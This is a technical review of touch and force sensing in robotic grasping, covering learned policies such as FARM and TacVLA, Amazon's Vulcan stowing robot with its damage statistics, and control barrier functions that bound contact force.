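A person records the demonstrations without a robot, doing the task with a gripper held in one hand. One fingertip carries a GelSight Mini, a gel-and-camera sensor, and the other has a matching pad without electronics. A camera on the gripper films the scene and printed markers on the fingers, which show how far apart the fingers are, while a motion-capture system tracks the gripper's position. The robot's own gripper has the same shape and the same sensors in the same places. Because the person squeezes the object directly, the recording captures the force that a skilled hand uses, which would be lost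 with coarse buttons or a remote-controlled arm. One expert recorded 30 demonstrations of each task.

A neural network called FEATS then turns each gel image into a map of the force pressing into the gel and the shear in two directions. It learned this from finite element analysis, which divides the gel into small pieces and computes how each one deforms under load. Adding up the pressing force over the map gives the grip force in newtons, whereas the cup controller's contact intensity had no physical unit. Helmut and colleagues warn that the estimates can be off, for example when the network is used with a different sensor.

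FARM is a diffusion policy, a type of learned policy that starts from random numbers and repeatedly refines them into a plausible movement. It receives the camera image, the finger gap, the gripper's pose (position and orientation), the force map and the total grip force. It predicts 32 steps and carries out 16 of them, each with a target pose, finger gap and grip force. A simple controller beneath the policy switches between the force and gap targets. When both the target force and the measured force exceed 0.5 N, it adjusts the gap at 25 Hz to reach the target force. Otherwise it follows the target gap, which the robot needs for approaching and releasing objects. The policy runs at 7 Hz.

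Helmut and colleagues tested FARM on three tasks. The robot pushed a plastic plant into moist soil, pulled a grape off a toothpick and put it in a bowl, and tightened a screw with an Allen key. They compared FARM with three simpler policies, each trained on the same demonstrations. The last three columns give successes in 20 attempts.

| Policy | Touch input | Gripper command | Plant | Grape | Screw |
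|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARM | Force map and total force | Gap and force | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Force-aware | Total force | Gap and force | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| Tactile-aware | Raw gel image | Gap | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Vision-only | None | Open or closed | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The vision-only policy always squeezed hard, which worked for the plant but crushed every grape. The tactile-aware policy often gripped too weakly and let objects slip, so it did worse than the vision-only policy on the plant. In the screw task, a single force value was not enough to keep the key straight in the screw head.

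### Why commanding force differs from observing it

A policy that uses touch only as an input still commands a finger gap rather than a force. With the stiffness of 500 N/m used earlier, a gap 2 mm too small adds 1 N, and two grapes can easily differ in width by 2 mm. The policy has to detect the excess force from its touch input and choose a wider gap at its next decision. If the policy instead commands a force of 1 N, it can use the same command for large and small grapes, because the controller finds the right gap for each between the policy's decisions.

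Helmut and colleagues describe no cap on the force that the policy can request, and a controller of this kind can overshoot its target. Guaranteeing a maximum force would require a separate limit and a proof that the system stays within it.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of commanding force. The tactile-aware and force-aware policies differ in both input and command, and no policy received the force map while commanding only a gripper gap. The screw task shows how much the input matters, since FARM succeeded 20 times and the force-aware policy only twice, although both command force. The vision-only policy's failure on grapes is weak evidence about cameras, because its gripper could only open or close fully.

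FARM's 0.5 N threshold, chosen because of noise in the force estimates, is a problem for the lightest objects. The disposable cup in the earlier study visibly deformed at about 0.5 N, so FARM would control its grip on such a cup using only the gap between the gripper's fingers until the cup had started to deform.

For the screw task, Helmut and colleagues also measured how closely each policy's grip forces matched the human expert's. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of forces would have to shift to match the other. It was 0.75 N for FARM, 1.66 N for the force-aware policy, 4.38 N for the tactile-aware policy and 5.05 N for the vision-only policy. This measure pools forces from every moment of every run, so a short spike barely changes it. A spike would matter most for the grape, but for that task they report only whether the fruit reached the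 bowl without visible damage. A run that left a bruise under the grape's skin, like those Beveridge and Nayar found in apples, would have counted as a success.

### A slow planner with a fast corrector

*Reactive Diffusion Policy*, whose wiping results were mentioned with the cup controller, uses touch to correct movements while the robot is carrying them out. The system has two networks that run at different speeds. Once or twice a second, the slow network plans the next action chunk from camera images and touch, and outputs it as a compressed code. The fast network uses that code and the newest touch reading to produce the actual movement, 24 times a second in the experiments. Each calculation takes less than a millisecond in the fast network and about 100 milliseconds in the slow one.

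The division of labour comes from the training. An encoder learns to compress recorded movements into codes, and the fast network learns to reconstruct the movements from the codes and the touch recordings. The code therefore needs to carry only the general course of the movement, and the fast network adds the details that depend on contact, such as backing off when the force rises suddenly. These corrections are smaller than a millimetre.

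In one test, a robot peeled a cucumber that a person held in the air. The score was the length of skin removed, relative to human demonstrations. A policy that used only cameras scored 0.44, and adding touch as an input made no real difference (0.39). The two-speed system scored 0.90 with a gel sensor and 0.95 with force estimates from the arm's joints.

The two policies had similar scores, 0.44 and 0.39, but touch input made contact gentler, a safety difference that the scores did not reflect. The camera-only policy often pressed so hard that the people holding the object had to move their hands to save the sensor. The policy with touch input rarely did so, but tended to get stuck on contact. In both cases the robot was pressing against an object held by a person, and nobody measured the load on that person's hand.

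The policy could instead use shorter chunks and check its sensors more often, but cutting the chunks from eight steps to two in the wiping task reduced the robot's success at grasping the eraser from 100 to 20 per cent. Human demonstrations contain pauses, and a policy that plans only a moment ahead tends to get stuck in them. Blending overlapping chunks, another common remedy, either caused the same problem or made the robot slow to react.

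In the test most relevant to fragile objects, two arms clamped a soft paper cup between two handles and lifted it. A clean lift scored 1, a lift that partly compressed the cup scored 0.5, and a failed lift scored 0. When the fast corrector used gel sensors, the system lifted the cup in all ten trials, but its mean score of 0.55 implies that it partly compressed nine of the ten cups. When the corrector used force estimates from the joints, the system lifted nine cups, and its mean score implies that seven of those lifts were clean. The camera-only policy, which lacked the corrector, lifted none.

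*Tube Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises designs of this kind because the correction works on a compressed code, which limits how fully a hand with many joints can react. Helmut and colleagues point out that the fast network also differs from FARM, since it controls the force that the arm exerts, while FARM controls the grip.

### Correcting a planned path to lower the force

A door handle can move only along an arc. If a robot's planned path leaves that arc, the hand strains against the hinge, and part of its force does nothing to open the door. *Ensuring Force Safety in Vision-Guided Robotic Manipulation via Implicit Tactile Calibration* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls this part the harmful force. Its system, SafeDiff, plans a series of hand positions from camera images, then uses the measured force to shift them back towards the arc. The robot's motors still receive only positions.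 The force readings come from sensors inside the arm, so the system is "tactile" only in a loose sense.

Wei and colleagues tested SafeDiff in 4,438 simulated scenes with doors that were not in its training data. The force correction reduced the average harmful force from 13.1 to 5.1 N and the maximum from 22.5 to 14.6 N. The share of doors opened safely rose from 51 to 81 per cent. With familiar doors, the average force fell only from 6.3 to 5.1 N, so the correction was most useful where the plan based on camera images was wrong.

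Tests on a real robot show why averages can mislead. When someone disturbed the robot as it opened a door, the average harmful force was 6.3 N, a third of the comparison system's 18.8 N, but the maximum was 28.1 N, not far below the comparison system's 31.9 N. Wei and colleagues define success as opening the door without exceeding 20 N. They report a 100 per cent success rate for this test, although at least one run must have exceeded that limit. The limit is itself an assumption about what would damage a door or a robot. A single spike in force can crack an egg, so a controller that lowers the average force but barely changes the peak would do little to protect it.

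### Touch in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy built on a network already trained on large collections of images and text, so it can follow instructions in words. One example is π0.5, which was one of the two policies in the cup study. In *TacVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added touch to π0.5 by fixing a pad with 120 pressure points to one finger. They converted the pad's readings into 36 tokens, the units in which the model also receives images and words. A gate sets the touch tokens to zero unless enough of the points register pressure, which keeps sensor noise and drift from disturbing the approach before contact.

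Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each task on 50 demonstrations. In four disassembly tasks, where the robot had to press, twist or slide a part free, the model with touch succeeded in 67 of 80 attempts and the model without it in 51. When the robot had to find and pick up an object inside a box that the cameras could hardly see into, the model with touch succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and the model without it in 2. Two smaller policies with the same touch data succeeded in 1 and 0 attempts at the box task, so the sensor alone doesn't explain the result. The sensor pad measures pressure but not shear, and the model outputs movement commands rather than force commands.

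*VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives π0.5 a force target for handling breakable objects. It draws each finger's current force as an arrow on the image from the wrist camera. A second image shows the hand holding the object correctly, with arrows for the desired forces. With both images, a robot hand lifted an egg in 70 per cent of 20 trials and a tube of toothpaste in 80 per cent, with breakage and leaks counted as failures. When the model received the same information as plain numbers for the current forces and words for the target, the rates were 35 and 5 per cent.

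Lee and Lim read the forces from the finger motors, which may differ from the force on the shell. The setting they chose to break the egg was 1 N per finger, about a fifth of the median breaking force in Park and colleagues' simulations. Anyone basing a safety limit on such readings would first need to check them against a force gauge at the fingertip.

*Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses touch to scale and shift the model's visual features instead of adding tokens, which keeps the computing load down. *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (2026) trains the part of the model that reads gel images on more than ten million samples paired with measured forces, so that it learns what an image means physically as well as what it looks like. *UniTacVLA* (2026) applies the two-speed idea to these large models.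 It predicts how the contact will change and uses both the predicted and the actual touch readings to correct slow action chunks.

### Where touch helped, and where it didn't

Most of these studies test one sensor with one design. The TacO benchmark by Zorin and colleagues is broader, covering six sensors with up to three tasks each. For every sensor and task, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations, one with touch data and one without. They left the sensor pads on the fingers in both cases so that the effect of a grippier surface would not be mistaken for a benefit of sensing. The table lists successes without touch, then with touch.

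| Sensor | Can of unknown weight (of 20) | Plug insertion (of 10) | Turning a container (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pressure pad | 10, 10 | – | 6, 8 |
| Resistive array | 14, 17 | 1, 3 | – |
| Liquid metal | 10, 15 | – | – |
| Contact microphone | 13, 18 | 2, 7 | – |
| Magnetic | 17, 18 | 3, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Gel and camera | 19, 16 | – | 2, 7 |

Touch helped most with the plug, whose prongs the cameras could not see during insertion, and with the container, which the robot had to turn on a table under steady pressure. It helped less with the can, where the cameras could provide most of the information the robot needed. Policies without touch tended to choose an average finger gap, which for a fragile object could be too loose when the object is full and too tight when it is empty.

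The gel-and-camera sensor, the most expensive of the six, was the only one whose touch policy did worse than the camera-only policy, with 16 successes instead of 19. With touch, the robot sometimes hit the table. The drop could easily be due to chance, and the same sensor gave the largest gain in the container task.

How the network processes a sensor's readings can matter more than the sensor itself. When Zorin and colleagues processed the resistive array's readings as an image, success with the can fell from 85 per cent to between 45 and 50 per cent, well below the rate for the policy without touch. Using a simplified summary of the gel sensor's image cut success with the container from 70 per cent to zero.

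Raw gel images have a further weakness, which Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Touch from Motion*, describe. An image of a finger pressing down can look almost the same as one of a finger letting go. Their remedy compares two movements at each point x of the gel: the total movement since before contact, M(x), and the movement since the previous frame, m(x). They multiply the two as vectors:

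C(x) = m(x) · M(x)

If a point has moved 3 pixels to the right in total and has just moved 1 pixel further, C is +3, which means the finger is pressing harder. If it has just moved 1 pixel back, C is −3, which means the finger is letting go. In a steady hold, C is close to zero because nothing has moved since the last frame. When the finger slides, C is positive in part of the gel and negative in another part.

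Xu and colleagues also explain why sight and touch are hard to combine. If a network joins the features from both, one sense can dominate the other. If separate policies for sight and touch each output a movement and the system blends the two, neither policy can use a clue that depends on both senses, such as a hand that looks well placed while its touch sensors detect no contact. Their design keeps separate parameters for each sense and exchanges information between the two streams throughout the network.

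### Reading contact from a bending gripper

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *VISTA* that a robot can do without the finger sensors discussed so far if its fingers bend visibly. A depth camera outside the hand tracks the inner edge of each soft finger 20 times a second, and a program measures how far points along that edge have moved relative to the finger's rigid base. If the average movement exceeds the usual noise, the program treats it as contact and passes the pattern of bending to the policy. The gripper costs 77 dollars and survived more than 1,000 demanding trials without structural damage, whereas gel surfaces wear out.

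With 20 demonstrations per task, the policy grasped objects of different widths in all ten trials. A strong camera-based policy succeeded in four, or five with an added wrist camera, and a policy with gel sensors succeeded in six. When writing brush strokes on paper, the system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the gel-sensor policy in two. When someone knocked an object out of the rising gripper, the robot went back and picked it up in four of five trials, while the camera-based policy kept raising the empty gripper every time. The robot also handled fresh tofu and playing cards without damage in every trial, though Chen and colleagues ran only five trials per setting in these tests.

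One experiment by Chen and colleagues bears directly on the question FARM left open, because it varies the input and the command separately. They trained policies on an object 4 cm wide and tested them on objects of other widths. Some policies commanded an absolute finger gap, and others a change from the current gap.

| Input | Absolute gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 50% | 50% |
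| With finger bending | 40% | 100% |

Neither the better input nor the better command helped alone. The policy that received the bending as input and commanded absolute gaps detected that it had not touched a narrow object. But it had never learned to command a gap below 4 cm, so the contact feedback was of little use, and the gripper stalled at about that width, opening and closing slightly.

The comparison with gel sensors is less convincing because the gel-sensor policy also used a different gripper. Soft fingers protect an object even without software. If they lowered the combined stiffness from 500 to 100 N/m, closing 2 mm too far would add 0.2 N instead of 1 N. So some of the advantage may come from the fingers rather than the camera's view of them. A fairer test would put touch sensors on the same soft fingers.

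Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a clear view of the fingers and enough light, and that it doesn't yet estimate force. It also makes sight and touch depend on the same equipment. If a person steps between the outside camera and the gripper, the robot may lose its view of the scene and its sense of contact at the same time, whereas a sensor in the finger would keep working.

### Peak force, damage and sensor faults

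These studies usually report task success, but much less often report the measurements that an assurance case for a fragile object would need.

| Study | Force during the trials | Damage to the object | Loss of a sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmut and colleagues | Spread of forces, for the screw only | Visible damage to a grape is a failure | Not tested |
| *Reactive Diffusion Policy* | Described, without peak values | A compressed cup lowers the score | Not tested |
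| Wei and colleagues | Average and maximum | Not observed; 20 N assumed harmful | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | None in the main results | None in the main results | Camera blocked |
| Lee and Lim | Average during a steady hold | Breakage is a failure | Not tested |
| Zorin and colleagues | None for the policies | Not recorded separately | Not tested; drift measured on a rig |
| Chen and colleagues | Finger bending, not force | Tofu and cards inspected | View partly blocked, for contact reading |

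Only Wei and colleagues report maximum force as a standard result, and their robot was opening doors. Several studies count damage as failure, but a combined failure rate doesn't separate crushing from dropping. In Zorin and colleagues' trials with the simple pressure pad, success rates for the heavy can were almost equal with and without touch, but the failures differed. The robot usually failed to lift the can fully without touch, whereas with touch it usually lifted the can and dropped it halfway to the target. With a bottle of acid, the second kind of failure would be far more dangerous.

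In the plug task, the policies with touch also kept pushing down when the plug didn't go in, and got stuck, because none of the demonstrations showed how to recover. These attempts count as ordinary failures in a success rate, regardless of the force on the plug.

None of these studies reports what happens when a touch sensor freezes, fails or drifts in the middle of a task. The published designs suggest that the effect depends on the fault. If FARM's target is 1 N and its gel image freezes at a reading of 0.8 N, the controller keeps closing the fingers, and the actual force can rise until the motor reaches its limit. If the reading drops to zero instead, the controller treats this as lost contact and switches to the target gap, which may be too tight or too loose. In TacVLA, a dead pad gives the same signal as an empty hand, so the gate shuts and the model continues on sight alone. With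 Xu and colleagues' method, a frozen image shows no recent movement and so resembles a steady hold.

These faults would be easy to test. An engineer could freeze the touch image, set it to zero, or add half a newton to the force reading during an ordinary grape trial, and record the peak force on an instrumented object. The same trials would show whether the robot detects the fault and stops, which is more important when the gripper has closed on a person's finger than on a grape.

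## Amazon's warehouse robots that stow by sight and touch

Most of the laboratory results so far come from ten or twenty trials per setting. Amazon has published the outcomes of 100,000 attempts by robots in a working warehouse, enough to measure even rare kinds of item damage.

The robots stow goods, Amazon's term for putting new arrivals into storage. The goods go into pods, which are fabric bookcases about 2.4 metres tall, divided into bins about 30 cm across. Small mobile robots carry the pods around the building, and elastic bands across each bin keep the contents from falling out. Amazon's workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that Amazon built to take over part of this work. Amazon launched it in May 2025 as part of a system named Vulcan, after three years of development according to Fortune (2025).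 Vulcan also includes a separate arm that picks goods out of the bins with a suction cup.

Vulcan started work in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* reported a plan for thousands of Vulcan robots worldwide. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that handle goods directly, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expects to more than double the number of these arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

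### How the cameras choose a gap

Four pairs of cameras photograph each pod as it arrives. The elastic bands partly hide the goods, so the engineers trained neural networks to predict the outline and distance of each item as if the bands weren't there. A program then estimates how much width could be available in each bin.

Suppose a bin is 30 cm wide and holds items 9, 7 and 6 cm wide, with a widest clear gap of 4 cm. Pushing the items together should leave 30 − 22 = 8 cm. The program uses the larger figure, 8 cm, as its estimate of the free space. If a robot made the last stow in that bin, the program can use a measurement instead. For example, if one item was a squashy bag of clothes, the robot might have pushed the contents aside to leave 10 cm and then inserted a 6 cm box. The program would record the remaining space as 10 − 6 = 4 cm.

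Estimates from the cameras alone were 36 mm too low on average. Adding measurements from earlier pushes removed almost all of that bias, but the individual errors still had a standard deviation of 34 mm, more than a tenth of the bin's width. The robot therefore has to check by touch whether the gap is there.

Up to 32 items wait on a shelf beside the robot, and a pod can have up to 52 bins available. To match items to bins, the program gives priority to the type of movement with the best record, then assigns the largest item to the smallest space that will hold it with a margin. It also avoids placing heavy items high in the pod.

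A newer version predicts how each option would change the number of items stowed per hour:

expected rate = p × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N / (T + t₀)

N is the number of items stowed so far and T is the time taken. The predicted chance of success is p, and t₁ and t₀ are the predicted times for a success and a failure. Suppose a robot has stowed 100 items in 1,600 seconds, or 225 an hour. With the average times and success rates Hudson and colleagues report, inserting an item into a clear gap would raise the expected rate to 225.4 an hour. Pushing other items aside first would lower it to 224.3, because that is slower and fails more often.

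The formula counts a failure only as lost time, so an item that breaks has the same effect on the rate as one that comes back intact. Maximising the rate therefore does not favour the gentler of two equally fast options. In a test on one robot, the newer version raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour, but Hudson and colleagues give no damage figures for that test.

### How force sensing governs the push

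The gripper holds the item between two paddles with conveyor belts on their inner faces, while another small robot hooks the elastic bands out of the way. If the gap in the bin is wide enough, the belts feed the item straight in. Otherwise the robot extends a thin aluminium plank from the gripper, slides it between the bin wall and the nearest item, and sweeps the contents sideways to make room.

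Vulcan's sense of touch is coarser than that of the gel-covered fingertips in the laboratory studies. A sensor at the base of the plank measures the total force and torque on the plank, and another measures how hard the paddles clamp. Neither sensor shows where on an item the force acts.

During the sweep, an admittance controller turns the measured force into movement. The simplest such controller sets the speed to v = k(F* − F), where F* is the target force, F the measured force and k a constant. If the target is 20 N and k is 10 mm/s per newton, the plank moves at 150 mm/s against 5 N of resistance, slows to 20 mm/s at 18 N and stops at 20 N. These values are illustrative, because Hudson and colleagues do not publish their target force. Their controller updates its commands 500 times a second and keeps the plank on a set path in the other directions so it doesn't hit the bin.

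A force limit of this kind has to be low enough for the weakest item in the bin. When the plank pushes on a row of items, nearly all the force passes through every item to the far wall, and friction with the shelf takes up the rest, so a push that only flattens a jumper also presses on the thin box behind it.

Once the plank has stopped, the robot compares the space it has made with the width of the item in the gripper. If the space is too small, the robot returns the item to the waiting shelf. Otherwise the belts eject it into the bin and the paddles close behind it. If the belts stall, or the paddles stay too far apart, the item is probably stuck, and the belts run backwards to retrieve it.

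These checks work less well on thin or soft goods, which transmit little force. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor, and the sensors did not detect the problem. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the robot, which now uses its cameras mainly for planning, also needs to watch the item during insertion.

The clamp is less refined than the sweep, since the paddles squeeze every item with the same 80 N. That is more than the median force that damaged a walnut in Park and colleagues' simulations, although broad paddles spread the load over a flat box. Amazon says in its launch statement that the paddles adjust their grip to the item's size and shape and that Vulcan can stop before doing any damage. The adjustable grip may belong to a different version of the machine, but the claim about damage does not match the published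 results.

### Missed stows, drops and damage

The robots had made more than 500,000 stows by the time of the paper. Hudson and colleagues analysed the latest 100,000 attempts, and human observers checked every outcome. About a fifth of the attempts needed a sweep.

| Outcome | All attempts | Without a sweep | With a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Missed stow, with the item kept safely in the gripper | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
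| Any defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |
| – item fell to the floor | 3.77% | not given | not given |
| – item damaged | 0.24% | not given | not given |
| – other, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | not given | not given |

Most failures were harmless missed stows. Damage was rare, but 244 cases are enough that chance has little effect on the overall rate. At these rates, a robot that stows 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day would damage about 13 items a day and drop nearly 200 more.

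More than a quarter of the damage came from items hitting the floor. Another 14 per cent came from inserting books, whose pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back. The clamp crushed lightweight boxes in 10 per cent of the damage cases, or about 24 times, and the plank damaged items in the bin in 6 per cent, or about 15 times. The plank's share is low partly because the robot used it in only a fifth of the attempts. Hudson and colleagues expect a lighter grip on light items to prevent much of the crushing.

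In 4.8 per cent of stows, the bands were still partly in the way, and a band could fling the item back out. By design, the robot went ahead even when it had detected the overlap, because 60 per cent of those attempts succeeded and trying took only a few seconds. This choice accounted for 19 per cent of the drops. Hudson and colleagues say the behaviour has to change as the system grows, and they are developing a program to abort such attempts.

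The reported damage rate may understate the true rate. The table's categories don't overlap, so a fall that broke an item apparently counts as damage and other falls as drops. On that reading, only about 2 per cent of falls caused recorded damage, even though the top of a pod is 2.4 metres up. Most of the goods may have been sturdy, or the observers may have missed breakage inside sealed packaging. The published figures also don't separate fragile goods from the rest. If the most delicate 5 per cent of items accounted for half the damage, their damage rate would be 2.4 per cent, ten times the average.

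In March 2025 the robots were nearly as fast as people, stowing an average of 224 items an hour against 243 for people working on the same floor. Hudson and colleagues don't report a damage or drop rate for those people, so the data can't show whether the robots handle goods more gently than people do.

### Items the robot never attempts

The 86 per cent success rate covers only items that had already passed several filters. A worker first takes each item out of a plastic crate, looks for existing damage and checks that the item is eligible, which rules out liquids, for example. The matching program then looks for a bin where the item should fit, and the item waits if there is none. The designers aimed to cover 80 per cent of the warehouse's items, and Amazon says that Vulcan as a whole can handle about 75 per cent of item types. Working out the share of all incoming goods that the robot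 could stow would require counting the refused items too.

Ineligible items never enter the system and are left to people. Items that the robot fails to turn into the right position can also go to a human stower. After a missed stow, the item goes back to the waiting shelf for another attempt, so one awkward item can account for several failures in the table.

The success rate of Vulcan's picking arm depends on whether it is measured against attempts or requests. Huxiu reports figures from an Amazon paper on 6,561 requests in early 2025, all of which had passed a filter for suitability. The arm tried to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, which is 91 per cent of attempts but 71 per cent of requests. In about 19 per cent of requests, the robot could not deal with the bands or find a low-risk way to take the item, and passed the job to a person. A mobile robot then had to carry the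 whole pod to a manual station, which can add to congestion in the warehouse.

Refusing doubtful items is a good way to prevent damage. But a robot could also lower its damage rate by refusing fragile goods more often, without handling items more gently, so an assurance case would need to include the refusal rate as well as the damage rate.

### People near the arm

Amazon argues that Vulcan improves safety mostly by reducing strain on workers. The robot works mostly on the top rows of the pods, which people can reach only from a step ladder, and the rows just above the floor, leaving people the rows at a comfortable height. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would make human stowers 4.5 per cent faster and remove the need for ladders there. The safety benefit is plausible, but neither they nor Amazon give injury figures to confirm it.

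The layout keeps people away from the arm during normal work. A worker at a separate station places items on a conveyor that feeds three robot cells, and mobile robots bring the pods. Working "alongside" the robots therefore seems to mean sharing a floor and a stock of pods, without having to reach into a bin next to a moving arm.

Hudson and colleagues do not describe any fence, gate or scanner around the cells. They mention the arm's protective stops only because the fast-moving frame that carries the arm can trigger them by accident. An assessor applying ISO 10218 would need to know what stops the arm when somebody approaches, and how reliably. This matters most after a failure, because a person has to deal with drops and damage, though a missed stow only loses time. Each robot drops nearly 200 items a day, so workers would have to approach it regularly even if they cleared the floor in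 batches.

Amazon and a union coalition disagree about whether robots make warehouses safer overall. According to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), the coalition found higher injury rates in Amazon's robotised warehouses than in its others between 2017 and 2020, while Amazon calls such findings flawed and outdated and says its recorded incident rate has fallen by 43 per cent since 2019. The union data predate Vulcan and Amazon's figure covers the whole company, so neither isolates the effect of robot arms.

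### The punctured can of bear repellent

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent discharged in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. The can held concentrated capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and workers reported burning throats and difficulty breathing.

Early accounts of the cause differed. CBS New York's *Animal Repellent Sickens Dozens Of Amazon Workers At New Jersey Warehouse* reported that John Nalbone, the township's spokesman, at first said the can had fallen off a shelf. In WPVI's *Amazon workers in New Jersey treated after bear repellent releases fumes* (2018), published the same day, he said an automated machine had accidentally punctured it. The next day, Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, attributed that finding to the official investigation, so the puncture is the better supported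 account. Headlines called the machine a robot, but "automated machine" could equally mean a conveyor or a mobile carrier. It was not Vulcan, which Amazon launched more than six years later.

The casualty counts also changed during the day. Business Insider's *About 80 people are sick after a can of bear repellent exploded* gave an early count of about 80 people treated, 20 of them in hospital. Youn and WPVI both report that 24 people were taken to hospital, one in critical condition, and about 30 more were treated at the warehouse, roughly 54 in total. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Amazon Workers Treated After Bear Repellent Releases Fumes* (2018) reported that by that evening Amazon expected everyone in hospital to be released within 24 hours, including the worker who had been in critical condition.

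The reports attribute these injuries to the fumes, not to contact with the machine. A contact limit would not have helped, and a fence would not have stopped the fumes. The result would have been much the same if the can had fallen, as it did according to the first account. Damage to a single item injured dozens of people, so a risk assessment for a handling robot has to cover the contents of the items it handles as well as contact with the machine.

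It also has to treat damage rates differently. Losing 0.24 per cent of stock may be a tolerable cost, but the same damage rate may not be tolerable for cans of pressurised irritant. Suppose 1,000 stowing robots each make 5,000 attempts a day, and one item in 10,000 is such a can. The robots would handle 500 of these cans a day and damage 1.2 of them. If one damaged can in 20 leaked, there would be about 22 leaks a year. All these inputs except the damage rate are invented, and the rate for metal cans could be much higher or lower than the average.

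The main safeguard in Hudson and colleagues' system is the worker who decides what the robot may handle. They list liquids as ineligible but do not say whether this is meant to protect people or stock, or whether it extends to aerosols. An assurance case that relied on the worker's check to keep hazardous contents away from the plank and the 80 N clamp would need evidence of how often the worker lets a prohibited item through, which they do not report. The check also covers only stowing. Amazon's launch page shows Vulcan's picking arm with a bottle of Febreze, a liquid air freshener, so the assessment for that arm would have to consider what happens when a bottle leaks or falls.

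## Proving that contact force stays below a limit

Amazon's damage rate covers only the goods its robots happened to handle. A proof goes further by showing that, under certain assumptions, the force on an object never exceeds a chosen limit, whatever command the robot receives. In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first feedback controller for a soft robot arm that provably keeps contact force within such a limit.

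Dickson and colleagues use an arm made of flexible segments that bend when pumps fill them with air. They argue that the controller has to limit the force, because a soft arm still presses too hard if the pumps drive it far enough. Engineers often describe soft robots as safe by nature because they give way on contact, and the paper disputes this. Its proof uses a control barrier function, a tool that engineers also apply to walking robots and drones.

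### A speed limit that tightens near the force limit

The idea is easiest to follow in a gripper that closes on an elastic object. Let F be the contact force and F_max the limit. The barrier function h is the margin that remains:

h = F_max − F

The gripper is safe while h is zero or more. A crude rule would let the fingers close freely until h reached zero and then stop them, which is too late for fingers already moving at speed. The cup controller's protection rule had this weakness, since it acted only after its reading had passed a threshold. A barrier function instead restricts how fast the margin may shrink:

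dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the margin's rate of change, and α is a constant the designer chooses. With α = 5 per second, a margin of 1 N may shrink by at most 5 N per second, and a margin of 0.1 N by at most 0.5 N per second. The permitted rate falls to zero along with the margin, so the force can approach the limit but never cross it.

Turning this into a command for the fingers takes a model of the contact. If the object and finger pads behave like a spring of stiffness k, closing at speed v raises the force by kv every second. The condition then becomes a cap on the closing speed:

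v ≤ α(F_max − F) / k

With F_max = 2 N, k = 500 N/m, α = 5 per second and a current contact force of 1 N, the cap on closing speed is 10 mm/s. At 1.8 N the cap is 2 mm/s, and at 2 N the fingers must stop closing. A larger α lets the gripper keep its speed for longer but leaves less room for error.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter built on this rule sits between the policy and the motors. When the cap is 10 mm/s, the filter passes a 6 mm/s command from the policy on unchanged and reduces a 25 mm/s command to 10 mm/s.

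With several motors, many commands would satisfy the limit, and the filter picks the one closest to the original. Suppose a policy commands two fingers to close at 12 and 6 mm/s, but their combined speed must not exceed 10 mm/s. The filter slows each finger by 4 mm/s, to 8 and 2 mm/s. The squares of those changes add up to 32, whereas slowing only one finger by 8 mm/s would give 64. Minimising a sum of squares under limits like this is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one very quickly. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) enforced 168 safety conditions on a simulated arm at more than 1,000 updates per second.

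Morton and Pavone also show that the "closest" command depends on what the designer measures. A filter that minimises changes to the joints can push the hand off its path, which would matter if the hand held an open flask. Their filter weighs changes to both the hand's movement and the arm's posture.

A fragile object needs a maximum grip force to prevent crushing and a minimum to prevent dropping. During a fast lift, the minimum can exceed the maximum, so no command satisfies both limits and the quadratic program has no solution. Morton and Pavone let their program break a limit in return for a heavy penalty, which they say enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it. For a gripper, the sizes of the penalties would determine whether it crushes the object or drops it. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) instead keeps its program solvable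 by always allowing the filter to reduce to zero the forces that a learned policy uses to move an object within the hand.

### From a force limit to a set of safe positions

Dickson and colleagues' filter limits where the tip of the arm may go, and a model of the surroundings links position to force. The filter does not measure force.

Dickson and colleagues draw the free space around the arm as a polygon whose edges are the surfaces it might touch. Each surface gives way like a spring of stiffness k, so the arm's tip can press in as far as F_max / k before it reaches the force limit, F_max. They move every edge outwards by that depth, and the tip may go anywhere inside the larger polygon except close to the corners, where it would press on two surfaces at once. They cut each corner off with a straight line, which excludes a little safe space but keeps the calculation simple.

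The tests used a force limit of 0.2232 N and a modelled stiffness of 11.16 N/m, which gives a depth of 2 cm. The paper also gives a maximum displacement of about 4.5 cm, which does not follow from those two figures.

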